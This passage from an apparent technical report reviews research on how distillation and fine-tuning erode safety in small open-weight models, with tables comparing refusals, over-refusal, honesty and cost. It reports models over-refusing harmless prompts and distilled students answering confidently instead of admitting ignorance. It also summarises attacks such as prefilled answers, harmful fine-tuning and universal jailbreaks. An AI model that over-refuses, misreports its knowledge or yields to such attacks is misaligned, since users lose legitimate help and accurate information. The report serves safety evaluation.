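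Filtering the student's normal answers for safety worked badly. Lee, Park and colleagues tried keeping a prompt only if all five of the student's answers to it were safe. A prompt that the student handles safely half the time passes this filter only 3% of the time, so most of the remaining prompts are ones the student already refuses. Qwen3 8B became slightly less safe after training on them.

ThinkSafe was tested with LoRA on seven reasoning models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. For Qwen3 4B, unsafe answers on HarmBench fell from 38.2% to 9.6%, and the average score on four mathematics and science tests rose from 74.5% to 77.2%. For Qwen3 0.6B, the smallest model, unsafe answers fell from 68.4% to 40.4%, but the reasoning score dropped by one point. XSTest refusals rose by at most 2 points. Adding a drift penalty on the harmless prompts made the 0.6B model even safer and recovered the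 lost reasoning point.

Training on another model's answers gave mixed results. When trained on reasoning from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 0.6B scored 5 points lower on reasoning. Qwen3 8B scored almost 3 points higher, but its unsafe rate on HarmBench rose from 35.1% to 41.2%. A different outside dataset made one model, an 8-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, safer than ThinkSafe did, but its reasoning score was about 3 points lower.

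Qwen3 1.7B had the largest loss, 22.6 points of reasoning, after training on safety data from R1-Distill 1.5B, a model of similar size from another family. R1-Distill is a weaker reasoner, and learning from it may explain part of the loss. But Qwen's average fell from 64.9% to about 42%, well below R1-Distill's 53.8%, so that can't explain all of it. The mismatch between the two models probably caused much of the loss, though this is a single pairing.

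#### On-policy self-distillation

ThinkSafe still trains the student on a fixed set of texts. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, May 2026) uses on-policy distillation instead. The teacher is a frozen copy of the same model that also receives a safety instruction, or an instruction to be helpful if the prompt is harmless.

The instruction first has to make the teacher's answers safer. Fu, Yu and colleagues wrote 30 candidate instructions and measured how often each turned an unsafe answer into a safe one. They used three of them for training, with rates ranging from 9% to 78%. In all three models they tried, instructions with higher rates produced safer students.

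They compared their method with ThinkSafe on the same prompts, this time training all parameters. Each cell gives the percentages before training, after ThinkSafe and after on-policy self-distillation. The harmless prompts come from WildJailbreak, and the last column is the average of five mathematics, science and coding tests.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Harmless prompts refused | Reasoning and coding |
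|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 65.9 / 19.0 / 15.4 | 0.2 / 24.4 / 7.6 | 51.7 / 44.3 / 48.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 49.2 / 13.8 / 3.9 | 0.0 / 7.6 / 20.8 | 71.4 / 67.8 / 72.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.3 / 1.1 / 1.9 | 0.5 / 14.9 / 11.3 | 84.0 / 83.3 / 86.6 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 73.3 / 42.0 / 32.3 | 0.5 / 27.0 / 8.7 | 61.2 / 57.6 / 60.9 |
| R1-Distill 8B | 54.8 / 10.0 / 8.8 | 0.5 / 14.6 / 8.1 | 73.0 / 71.1 / 71.8 |

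On-policy training averaged 3.0 points higher than ThinkSafe in the last column and scored 4.0 points higher on a combined safety score. More than half of the 3.0-point gap comes from one coding test with 164 problems. Training all the parameters may also have put ThinkSafe at a disadvantage. ThinkSafe lowered Qwen3 0.6B's GSM8K score by 9 points here, but hardly lowered it when Lee, Park and colleagues used LoRA.

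The middle column shows over-refusal from safety training that XSTest barely detected. After training with ThinkSafe, Qwen3 0.6B refused 5% of XSTest's harmless prompts but 24% of WildJailbreak's. Lee, Park and colleagues measured over-refusal only on XSTest, so their figures may understate it.

On-policy training should also help a student stop after an answer has started harmfully, and the results support this. When the experimenters supplied the start of a harmful answer, Qwen3 0.6B continued harmfully 51.2% of the time before training, 5.7% after ThinkSafe and 2.3% after on-policy training. ThinkSafe achieved most of this reduction without on-policy training. Against an attacker that keeps rewording its request, on-policy training did worse than ThinkSafe for three of the five models. On-policy training is also slow. In Lee, Park and colleagues' tests on Qwen3 0.6B, a similar on-policy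 method took 37 hours and ThinkSafe took 3.

Both methods rely on the student already being able to refuse when told to. A student distilled from a base model may lack this ability and would then need refusals from another source.

### Repairing a model after the damage

A developer who discovers the problem after fine-tuning usually has two useful models, the original, which still refuses, and the fine-tuned one, which can do the task. Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, published in July, use both as teachers. The procedure is short:

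1. Freeze the original model as the safety teacher and the fine-tuned model as the task teacher.
2. Make another copy of the fine-tuned model. This is the student.
3. Collect task examples and harmful prompts, label each with its source, and put them all in one prompt format.
4. For each example, pick the teacher by the label. Harmful prompts go to the safety teacher and task examples to the task teacher.
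5. At each token, compare the student's probabilities with that teacher's, and update the student to reduce the difference.
6. Repeat for two passes through the data.

The comparison in step 5 uses only the teacher's K most likely tokens (50 in the main recipe) and lumps the rest together:

ℓ_t = Σ_{v in top K} q(v)·ln[q(v)/p(v)] + q̄·ln(q̄/p̄)

q and p are the teacher's and student's probabilities, and q̄ and p̄ are the probabilities each assigns to all other tokens combined. The student starts out identical to its teacher on task examples, so the loss starts at zero and grows only if the safety training changes the student's predictions on those examples. The published algorithm never has the student write an answer, so it is closer to ordinary logit-based distillation than the paper's title suggests.

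Guo, Ma and colleagues first damaged three models by mixing 1,500 harmful examples into training data for writing SQL queries. The table gives percentages for models that were damaged, repaired and tested in their normal chat template.

| Model | Unsafe, original | Unsafe, damaged | Unsafe, repaired | SQL correct, damaged | SQL correct, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.7 | 62.1 | 2.4 | 61.1 | 62.6 |
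| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.3 | 61.6 | 7.9 | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.4 | 63.3 | 5.3 | 69.3 | 68.9 |

The repair restored nearly all the lost safety with almost no loss in task performance. For Llama, 1,500 examples and 15 minutes were enough. More data didn't reliably help. With 3,250 examples, 9.3% of answers were still unsafe, so single runs seem to vary by several points. Without the task teacher, the SQL score dropped by 4 to 8 points and safety hardly changed.

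The choice of prompt format matters much more. When the harmful training had used the chat template but the repair used a plain format, 26% to 42% of Llama's answers in the chat template were still unsafe, however much data the repair used. Guo, Ma and colleagues also took a Llama repaired in the matching format and switched it to the plain format, and its unsafe rate rose from 2.4% to 19.7%. The original Llama's rate in the plain format was 18.6%, so the repair had made the model about as safe as the original in both formats, though Guo, Ma and colleagues take the rise as a sign that repairs are superficial. Four rival repair methods did worse in the plain format, at 22% to 42%.

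The method needs an original model that was safe. Guo, Ma and colleagues didn't report over-refusal, and they repaired only damage from harmful data. The milder damage from harmless data should be easier to undo, but that would need testing.

Another approach chooses among the model's answers without changing the model. Pathmanathan and Huang noticed that their students' unsafe answers were closer to the student's behavior before distillation than the safe answers were. They sampled eight answers per prompt and kept the one whose internal activity least resembled the earlier model's. This reduced the attack success rate on three tests by 28% to 35% relative to its previous value. It also lowered mathematics scores by 7.6% and knowledge scores by 11.4%. The method requires generating eight answers for every question and keeping a second model in memory.

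### Protection built in before release

None of the main experiments above fine-tuned the protected model a second time, so a company that uses ThinkSafe or a drift penalty doesn't know how much safety behavior will remain after a customer trains the model again. Two other lines of work address this directly.

One method is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. A list of keywords flagged documents that might relate to biological threats. For part of the data in one version, a small classifier then decided which flagged documents to remove. The strictest filter removed 8–9% of documents, and the filtering used less than 1% of the training compute. The filtered models scored no better than chance on one form of a test of related biology knowledge, and they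 lost no measurable general ability.

O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models for 10,000 updates on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed from their pretraining data. The filtered models resisted learning the missing knowledge far better than models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous subjects.

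Filtering removes knowledge but doesn't teach refusal. The filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, and no combination of defenses withstood both retraining and such a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues also examined another group's models, which were pretrained on data that excluded toxic text, and found that they weren't consistently harder to retrain. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from few documents, but not for general tendencies such as a willingness to comply. Their own models had no instruction tuning, so the experiment doesn't show how refusal would have fared. A student model pretrained on filtered data could presumably also regain the knowledge from an unfiltered teacher's answers.

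The other line of work tries to make refusal itself hard to remove. Some of these safeguards are designed to stop harmful training from making progress, and others to make the model useless if the training succeeds. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six of these safeguards on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, continuing harmful training for longer than the usual tests do. In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than at release, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1.

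The count of 72 is of limited use because a safeguard that greatly slowed the damage would still count as a failure. Comparison with an unprotected model is more informative. On Llama 3.1 8B, in the most aggressive setting, the six protected versions finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected one finished at 0.528, so the safeguards had almost no effect. One safeguard worked on Zephyr 7B, keeping harmfulness at or below 0.07, but it lowered the model's general ability score to 0.43 before the attack, compared with 0.66 for the unprotected version.

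These tests used deliberately harmful data, which tests safety behavior more harshly than a company's customer-service transcripts would. *TamperBench* (2026), a public toolkit, covers both harmless and hostile retraining, and its developers have run it on 21 open-weight models. Model developers rarely publish such tests. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model with known reports of hostile fine-tuning tests before release.

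### The minimum check before and after training

No method is reliable across models and tasks, so whoever trains a small model has to test it. A minimal test would run one fixed set of prompts on the model before training and again on the exact version to be deployed. The harmful prompts could be DirectHarm4, plus some that supply the start of a harmful answer. The harmless prompts should include XSTest and ordinary questions from the deployer's own field. A few hundred factual questions, some of them beyond the model's knowledge, would show whether it still answers "I don't know" when it should and whether its stated confidence still matches its accuracy.

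Both runs need the same chat template, system prompt and sampling settings as the deployed model. If users can change the template, it is worth doing a second pair of runs without it, with the original model tested in the same format. The judge model should not be the one that filtered the training data, and a person should read a sample of its verdicts from each run, including those on any answers that are unfinished or just a letter.

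The results are easiest to interpret prompt by prompt. Let b be the number of harmful prompts whose answers went from safe to unsafe, and c the number that went the other way. Chance is an unlikely explanation, at the usual 95% level, if

|b − c| > 1.96·√(b + c)

With 400 prompts, 16 changes for the worse and 4 for the better pass this test because the difference of 12 exceeds the threshold of 8.8, although the unsafe rate has risen by only 3 percentage points. If there are 8 changes for the worse and 4 for the better, the result does not pass, because the difference of 4 is below the threshold of 6.8. The same calculation works for harmless prompts that the model has begun to refuse.

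If the student starts as a base model, developers also need to compare it with its teacher, because the base model had no refusals to lose. If they find a problem and add safety examples to fix it, those examples can't include the test prompts, or the next run will mostly measure memorization.

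## Tests of released models

Many companies download a finished small model and never see its training data. They can still test it, and researchers do the same by comparing a released model with a related or hosted one. These comparisons show how models behave as people use them. They are much weaker evidence of why the models behave that way, because two released models almost always differ in several ways.

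### DeepSeek's six students

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its large reasoning model R1 and six students of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek made the students by response-based distillation, training Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 written examples. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared each student with the chat version of the same Qwen or Llama model.

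The researchers, from the telecommunications company China Unicom, used a two-part Chinese benchmark. Multiple-choice questions test whether a model recognizes risky content, and about 460 open questions test whether it declines risky requests. Each table cell gives the chat version's percentage, then the student's.

| Student | Risky content recognized | Risky questions refused | Harmful answers |
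|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 51.5 / 54.4 | 59.0 / 59.0 | 15.8 / 7.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 70.0 / 66.5 | 64.2 / 60.5 | 7.1 / 3.0 |
| Llama 8B | 69.2 / 76.5 | 60.7 / 59.4 | 3.7 / 3.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 91.6 / 81.9 | 63.9 / 59.4 | 0.0 / 1.3 |
| Qwen 32B | 87.7 / 82.1 | 63.7 / 62.9 | 0.0 / 0.9 |
| Llama 70B | 87.4 / 82.6 | 52.5 / 55.1 | 6.9 / 3.5 |

Zhang, Lei and colleagues conclude that distillation generally made the models less safe. The recognition scores support this for four of the six students, but the refusal rates and harmful-answer counts hardly do. No refusal rate moved by more than 5 points, which could be chance on a test of this size. Harmful answers became rarer in four students and rose by six in Qwen 14B and four in Qwen 32B.

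Other results in the study show clearer losses. All six students were worse than the chat versions at recognizing discrimination, and Qwen 7B's score on those questions fell from 61.5% to 36.1%. For Qwen 7B and 14B, the share of answers that handled a risky question responsibly, with constructive guidance, fell by 13 percentage points.

Llama 8B's better recognition may have little to do with safety. Zhang, Lei and colleagues suggest that the model had previously been trained on little Chinese text and that DeepSeek's examples, many of them in Chinese, helped it understand the questions.

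### What the students were before

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek trained five of these six students from base models rather than chat versions. Qwen 14B's student, for example, never went through the safety training that made the chat version of Qwen 14B so good at this test. Both models were trained from the same base model, so the gap between them reflects the difference between DeepSeek's training and Qwen's, and is not evidence that distillation removed any safety behavior.

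Llama 70B is the exception because DeepSeek started from the chat version. After distillation, it recognized risky content less often but gave half as many harmful answers (16 instead of 32), and its refusal rate barely changed. This is the only true before-and-after comparison in the table, and it doesn't show a general loss of safety.

For students that started as base models, the teacher is a better comparison. R1's results can be calculated from the averages that Zhang, Lei and colleagues give with and without it. R1 recognized about 71% of the risky content, refused about 68% of the risky questions and gave harmful answers to three questions (0.7%). Every student refused less often than R1. Qwen 14B and 32B gave almost as few harmful answers as R1, while the other four students gave between 14 and 33. Four of the six students recognized more of the risky content than R1 did, so they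 can't have learned all of that ability from their teacher's behavior.

The order in which DeepSeek trained R1 may explain part of the shortfall in refusals:

1. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to improve R1's reasoning.
2. The resulting checkpoint wrote about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, partly from the training data of its earlier model V3.
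3. DeepSeek trained R1 further on a mixture of tasks, with a reward model that scored the safety of its answers. The preference-based rewards came only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

The students trained on the examples from the second step, so R1 generated their reasoning examples before its safety reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* describes no such step for the students. The paper's breakdown of the data has categories for mathematics, code, science, logic and general tasks but none for safety. The V3 examples may well include refusals, though their number is unknown.

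A student model may also have learned to refuse before distillation. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports results for three recent base models, with no instruction tuning, on 200 plainly harmful requests. Qwen refused 97.5% of them, Llama 47.5% and Ministral 29.5%. The paper suggests that developers now filter pretraining data for safety or add safety examples to it. If the base models used for R1's students also refused harmful requests, the students could have kept that behavior through distillation without learning anything about safety from R1.

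Separating these explanations would require training two copies of one base model on the same prompts, one with answers R1 generated before its safety training and the other with answers it generated afterward. DeepSeek could run this experiment, but outside researchers with only the released models can't.

### Repairing the students

Zhang, Lei and colleagues also tried to improve the students by training all their parameters on about 50,000 examples, some about safety and some containing step-by-step reasoning. On average, recognition of risky content rose from 74.0% to 83.1%, refusals rose from 59.4% to 66.9%, and harmful answers fell from 3.1% to 1.6%. All three averages were then better than those of the chat versions.

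The students kept most of their reasoning ability. They lost at most 3.1 points in mathematics and 4.1 points in programming, and Qwen 14B gained 5 points on difficult science questions. However, the safety examples concentrated on subjects that the safety benchmark also covers, such as discrimination and infringement of rights, so the safety improvement may be smaller on other subjects.

The researchers didn't test how often the repaired students refuse harmless requests, which can be the main drawback of safety training. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), R1's Qwen 7B student refused 1.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest before safety training, and 36.4% and 41.2% after training with two other methods. Both methods made it refuse every harmful request that it could find stated directly in a long text, but it was still less reliable when it had to piece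 the request together. ThinkSafe raised XSTest refusals by at most 2 points in similar models, so a large increase isn't inevitable.

### Ignorance, bias and privacy

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* covers honesty as well as harm. Kini, Reddy and colleagues compare three ways of turning a chat model into a reasoning model, which they call supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation. For distillation, they test four models distilled from R1.

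The clearest result comes from questions about news from August to December 2025, after every model's training cutoff, which an honest model should usually decline to answer. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model declined and the percentage that it answered without giving the right answer. The last two columns are 100 minus the sum of the published percentages of correct and declined answers.

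| Student | Declined, chat version | Declined, student | Wrong, chat version | Wrong, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 29.1 | 13.5 | 59.6 | 80.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 16.5 | 12.2 | 70.4 | 77.0 |
| Llama 8B | 37.0 | 6.5 | 47.8 | 75.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 24.4 | 0.4 | 56.1 | 76.5 |

The students declined only 8.15% of the questions on average, compared with 26.7% for the four chat versions, and answered more than three quarters incorrectly. Qwen 14B's chat version declined questions from 2025 more than twice as often as questions from 2023, so its refusals depended partly on whether it could have learned the answer. Its student declined almost no questions from either year, and apparently only one in total.

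Some of the wrong answers may have been unfinished or correct in different words. The prompt also asked for only an exact answer, which would discourage any model from admitting ignorance. But the chat versions received the same prompt, and all four students did worse than they did. This is some of the best direct evidence that released students can be less honest than comparable chat models, although it again compares siblings. The 1.5B and 7B students are even more distantly related to the chat models, because DeepSeek built these students from versions of Qwen specialized in mathematics, while Kini and colleagues compared them with general chat models.

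The averages for bias and toxicity hide large differences between students. Kini and colleagues report that agreement with stereotyped statements rose from 4.9% for chat models to 10.5% for distilled ones under a neutral prompt. Nearly all of the increase came from Qwen 1.5B, whose student agreed 39% of the time, compared with 16% for its chat version. The other three students each agreed at most 2% of the time. Toxicity rose in Qwen 1.5B and Llama 8B but fell in Qwen 7B and 14B.

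Distillation apparently improved privacy. The test prompt lists several people's details, including email addresses and passwords, and then asks for one of them. When the prompt also contained three examples of an assistant giving out such details, the chat versions gave out the requested detail at least 95% of the time, compared with an average of 49.7% for the students. But the students explicitly refused only about 15% of these requests, so in roughly a third of cases they neither refused nor gave the detail. They may simply have been worse at following the examples.

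The improvement looks more like real caution when the three examples showed an assistant refusing. The students then refused about 86% of the requests, and the four chat versions about 70%. With no examples, most models gave out the details most of the time, and Qwen 7B's student was worse than its chat version.

Kini and colleagues also report that average safety fell from 80% to 20% on HADES, a set of requests about subjects like violence and fraud. The difference in questions may explain why China Unicom found low rates of harmful answers in the same family of students. A model can answer a Chinese question about discrimination harmlessly without refusing it, but there is often no safe way to help with fraud.

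#### Were these really three methods?

The three routes overlap too much for the study to isolate the effect of distillation. DeepScaleR 1.5B, in the reinforcement learning group, is R1's 1.5B student with further training. Its average toxicity under a neutral prompt is 23.6%, almost the same as the original student's 23.3%. The supervised fine-tuning group consists of the s1.1 models, which are Qwen chat models fine-tuned on reasoning that R1 generated. This report counts that as response-based distillation too.

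The s1.1 models did worst on several tests, but some of their failures probably don't reflect a change in values. The smallest one gave no usable verdict on any of 1,000 short moral questions, and the evaluation counted all of these responses as refusals. After seeing five worked examples, it gave a verdict every time. This looks much more like trouble with the required format than moral caution.

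### Under attack

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 open-weight models from 13 families, including R1's original students and a newer one built on Qwen3 8B. The R1 students were consistently less safe than the comparison models and were among the three most vulnerable families.

Li and colleagues tested models under harsher conditions than ordinary use. They added text to harmful prompts or wrote the beginning of the model's answer, and kept the worst result for each set of prompts. Writing the beginning of the answer was especially effective, raising the attack success rate against one 36-billion-parameter model from 0.6% to 96.5%.

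The scoring also puts reasoning models at a disadvantage, because a response counts as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer is harmful, and ordinary chat models have no separate reasoning to score. On HarmBench, without DeepSeek's filter, 58.0% of R1's responses were safe when only the final answer counted, but 35.0% were safe when the reasoning counted too. The students' poor ranking may therefore come partly from reasoning that a deployer could hide from users.

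Still, reasoning doesn't have to make a model unsafe. The three safest models in the study all reason before answering, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. Li and colleagues attribute their safety to the reasoning itself, but these models also had different developers and safety training from the models distilled from R1.

### What a hosted model's filter adds

Comparisons of open and hosted models often compare a model on its own with a model inside a product. DeepSeek tested the same R1 weights with and without the filter from its own service, so the difference can be measured. The filter searches for risky keywords and sends any conversation that contains them to V3, which checks it against a list of safety rules. The service can then withdraw the answer.

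DeepSeek wrote 1,120 risky questions in Chinese and English and had GPT-4o judge the answers. DeepSeek counted an answer as safe if it responded to the question with suitable cautions, and counted plain refusals separately. These are some of the results from *DeepSeek-R1*, in percent.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| R1 without filter | 25.2 | 5.6 |
| R1 with filter | 8.5 | 27.3 |
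| Qwen2.5 72B (open) | 13.8 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o (hosted) | 22.0 | 17.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (hosted) | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| o1 (hosted) | 9.0 | 50.4 |

The filter cut R1's unsafe answers by about two thirds. This 16.7-point drop is larger than the gap between any two of the other companies' models in the table. Someone who downloads R1 and runs it without a filter therefore gets a much less safe system than DeepSeek's own. The filter also lowered the share of safe, informative answers from 69.2% to 64.2%, so it must have withdrawn some acceptable answers.

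The open Qwen2.5 72B did better than GPT-4o and nearly as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It averaged 95.3% on six public safety benchmarks, slightly above all three hosted models from other companies. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and 72 billion parameters is more than most small deployments use, but the result shows that open weights don't by themselves make a model unsafe.

Small open models also do well on plain harmful requests. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), Qwen3 8B answered AdvBench prompts safely 99.0% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B 94.8%, but DeepSeek's older 7B chat model did so only 54.8% of the time. A hosted model can't score much higher than 99%, so this kind of test wouldn't show most of the advantage that a filter or stronger training might give under attack.

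### The Safety Index and GLM-5.2

The testing company Artificial Analysis introduced the most recent broad comparison, the Safety Index, on December 1 in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index covers 56 models and combines five evaluations. Each model's score depends on how often it refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless requests on the same subjects, with refusals weighted more heavily.

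Artificial Analysis tests hosted models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This is a sensible way to estimate what a determined person could get from each model, since anyone running the weights can leave out the classifier. But it doesn't compare the models' training. If a hosted model scores 20 points higher than an open one, the developer's classifier could account for any part of the difference.

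It may also be the wrong comparison for a business that plans to put its own guard model around an open one. The business would need to test the whole system and compare it with the hosted product on the same prompts. The Index also doesn't measure honesty. Its first version covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as those involving weapons or child safety, and leaves sycophancy, deception and bias for later.

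The safety nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on tasks in offensive cybersecurity and in biology that could serve either research or harm. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relies on TechCrunch's reporting. Anthropic's hosted Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cybersecurity test.

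The difference in refusals alone doesn't show which model behaved better. Claude's refusals would seriously hinder a security team testing its own network, and a model that helps with every dual-use task might still refuse a request clearly aimed at killing people. But refusing nothing is worrying in a model that SaferAI considers only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in these fields.

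Hosted models have weaknesses too. The Next Web also reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat refusal across many subjects) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Several providers also let users write the beginning of the model's answer, which worked so well in Li and colleagues' tests. A provider can fix these problems for all its users at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version and hope people switch to it.

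GLM-5.2 is too large for its result to reveal much about how a 7-billion-parameter student would behave. The result is more relevant to choosing a teacher, because a developer who collects GLM-5.2's answers to sensitive technical questions should expect few refusals.

### If someone removes the refusals

These tests take each model as its developer released it. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI instead estimated how dangerous the model could become if someone modified it to do harm. It trained the larger version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, without its usual refusals, and compared the result with its hosted model o3 and with other open-weight models. OpenAI judged that even this modified model stayed below the level its policy treats as high risk and added little to what other open models could already do.

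OpenAI's argument for releasing gpt-oss does not depend on the model refusing harmful requests. Li and colleagues found that gpt-oss may be among the hardest open models to trick, but OpenAI assumed that a capable attacker would remove this protection entirely. It considered the model acceptable to release because the model's knowledge or abilities were too limited to enable serious harm.

The estimate is therefore reassuring only about one model at one time. A stronger model could fail the same test, and OpenAI both designed the test and had an interest in passing it. Small students probably pose less of this kind of risk because they are less capable, but their owners would have to test this in the relevant fields. The estimate also doesn't cover everyday failures, such as a customer-service model giving dangerous medical advice, which can happen without an attacker or much capability.

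### Do unauthorized copies lack safeguards?

There is good evidence for the Frontier Model Forum's claim that safety measures don't necessarily transfer to unauthorized distilled copies of a model. Developers of hosted models often go further and warn that such copies lack safeguards, but the measurements don't show that copies have none.

A copy of a model doesn't include the provider's filters. If R1 is typical, their absence alone could triple the rate of unsafe answers to risky questions.

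Deliberately collecting a teacher model's refusals and training a student on them doesn't always make the student safer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained Gemma on answers to 28,000 harmful prompts, and it became less safe. But a student may still refuse harmful requests because its base model already refused many of them, or because its developer added safety training after distillation, as China Unicom did with 50,000 examples for models distilled from R1.

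No published test seems to compare a known unauthorized copy with the model it came from. Even identifying a copy can be difficult. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the web pages used to pretrain its base model contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so the model may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek says it didn't deliberately add such answers in the final phase of pretraining. GLM-5.2's failure to refuse would fit the developers' warning, but SaferAI's test doesn't show which models, if any, supplied GLM-5.2's training answers.

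R1's students are the closest available substitute for models distilled without permission, because DeepSeek used the same basic method that an unauthorized copier would. They showed some safety behavior, refusing more than half of the risky questions in China Unicom's test. But they did badly under attack, and their answers rarely acknowledged that they had no information about recent events. DeepSeek was entitled to distill R1, and it could have given the students the same safety training as R1 because it owned the reward model used in that training. This suggests that a student's safety depends more on what its developer does after distillation than on whether the teacher's owner gave permission.

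## What the evidence means for the cost of replacing hosted models

Companies usually compare models by price per million tokens, but the price of a hosted model also covers safety work that anyone running open weights must do themselves or go without. The provider trains the model to refuse harmful requests, screens requests and answers, watches for misuse across all its customers, and updates the model or its filters when someone finds a way around these safeguards.

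The only safeguard that comes with a downloaded model is whatever safety training survived distillation. Its owner has to supply filtering and monitoring and install new versions. If the owner also fine-tunes the model, refusal rates can fall by a few to several tens of percentage points, so the owner has to test for that loss and repair it.

Customers of hosted models still have to do some work themselves. The provider doesn't check whether a bank's chatbot gives sound advice about its mortgages. Fine-tuning a hosted model can also weaken its refusals, as Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed with GPT-3.5 Turbo. A fair comparison therefore counts only the extra work that open weights require.

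### Prices and usage in late 2026

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, according to Bien's *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*. Claude Sonnet 5 costs $3 and $15 from September, according to the price list in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock*. Small hosted models are far cheaper. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on July 30, to $0.20 and $1.20, according to the software vendor Akka. Amazon's own open-weight model Ergo, released on December 1, costs $1 and $3 on Bedrock, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

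The last column of the table shows the cost, at these prices, of a typical customer-service exchange, which I assume has 1,500 input tokens and 500 output tokens.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | One request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (hosted only) | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.0160 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (hosted only) | $3.00 | $15.00 | $0.0120 |
| Ergo (open weights, on Bedrock) | $1.00 | $3.00 | $0.0030 |
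| GPT-5.6 Luna (hosted only) | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.0009 |

Ergo costs more than three times as much per request as Luna, so open weights aren't always the cheap option.

Open-weight models have spread quickly, but their share of spending is much smaller than their share of tokens. In July they handled 36% of the tokens on the gateway of Vercel, which routes developers' requests to many different models, but received less than 9% of the spending there. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that their share of tokens was 56% by August. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that the share rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November among business customers of the data company Databricks. *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (凤凰网, 2026), an article from a Chinese news site, cites a survey of nearly 400 AI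 leaders at American companies, which found that open models took only 4% of their spending on models. None of these figures separates models with a few billion parameters from open models hundreds of times larger.

Some companies report large savings. Lindy, a startup whose monthly API bill had exceeded its payroll, told 凤凰网 that replacing Claude with DeepSeek-V4 cut its inference costs by about 95% without lowering its success rate. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase nearly halved its AI spending after making GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.7 the default models for its engineers. Neither figure shows what the company spends on testing or filtering.

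### What a passed task costs

Amazon's tests of Ergo show how much a low price can overstate the saving. On AI SWE, Amazon's internal set of software tasks, Ergo passed 65.4% of the tasks at an average cost of $1.41 each, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85.3%, according to Amazon (2026). Amazon's cloud business, AWS, puts Ergo's cost at a tenth of Opus's, which implies about $14.10 per task for Opus. The cost per passed task is then

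Ergo: $1.41/0.654 ≈ $2.16

Opus: $14.10/0.853 ≈ $16.53

so each passed task costs about 7.7 times less with Ergo.

This still treats a failed task as free apart from its tokens. The Rundown AI advises teams to count retries and human review as well, and these can reverse the result. Suppose that an engineer has to find and fix every failure, at a cost of h dollars each. The two models cost the same when

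1.41 + 0.346·h = 14.10 + 0.147·h

which gives h ≈ $64. An engineer who costs $100 an hour uses that up in less than 40 minutes, so for work that people have to repair by hand, Opus may well be cheaper.

If an automatic test can catch the failures, a team can try Ergo first and send only the failed tasks to Opus. That costs 1.41 + 0.346·14.10 ≈ $6.29 per task, less than half the price of using Opus for everything, and should solve at least as many tasks. But few tasks outside software have such a test.

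The gap between the models also depends heavily on the task. In Amazon's own runs, Ergo slightly outscored Opus on the public coding benchmark DeepSWE (74.2% against 71.3%), but it passed 20.5% of Amazon's longest tasks, while Opus passed 60.1%. When Bien used both models for one real job, preparing the web page for a podcast episode, Opus cost $1.04, three to five times as much as Ergo, which cost between $0.21 and $0.35. Ergo's result had 20 verified links, and Opus's had 32.

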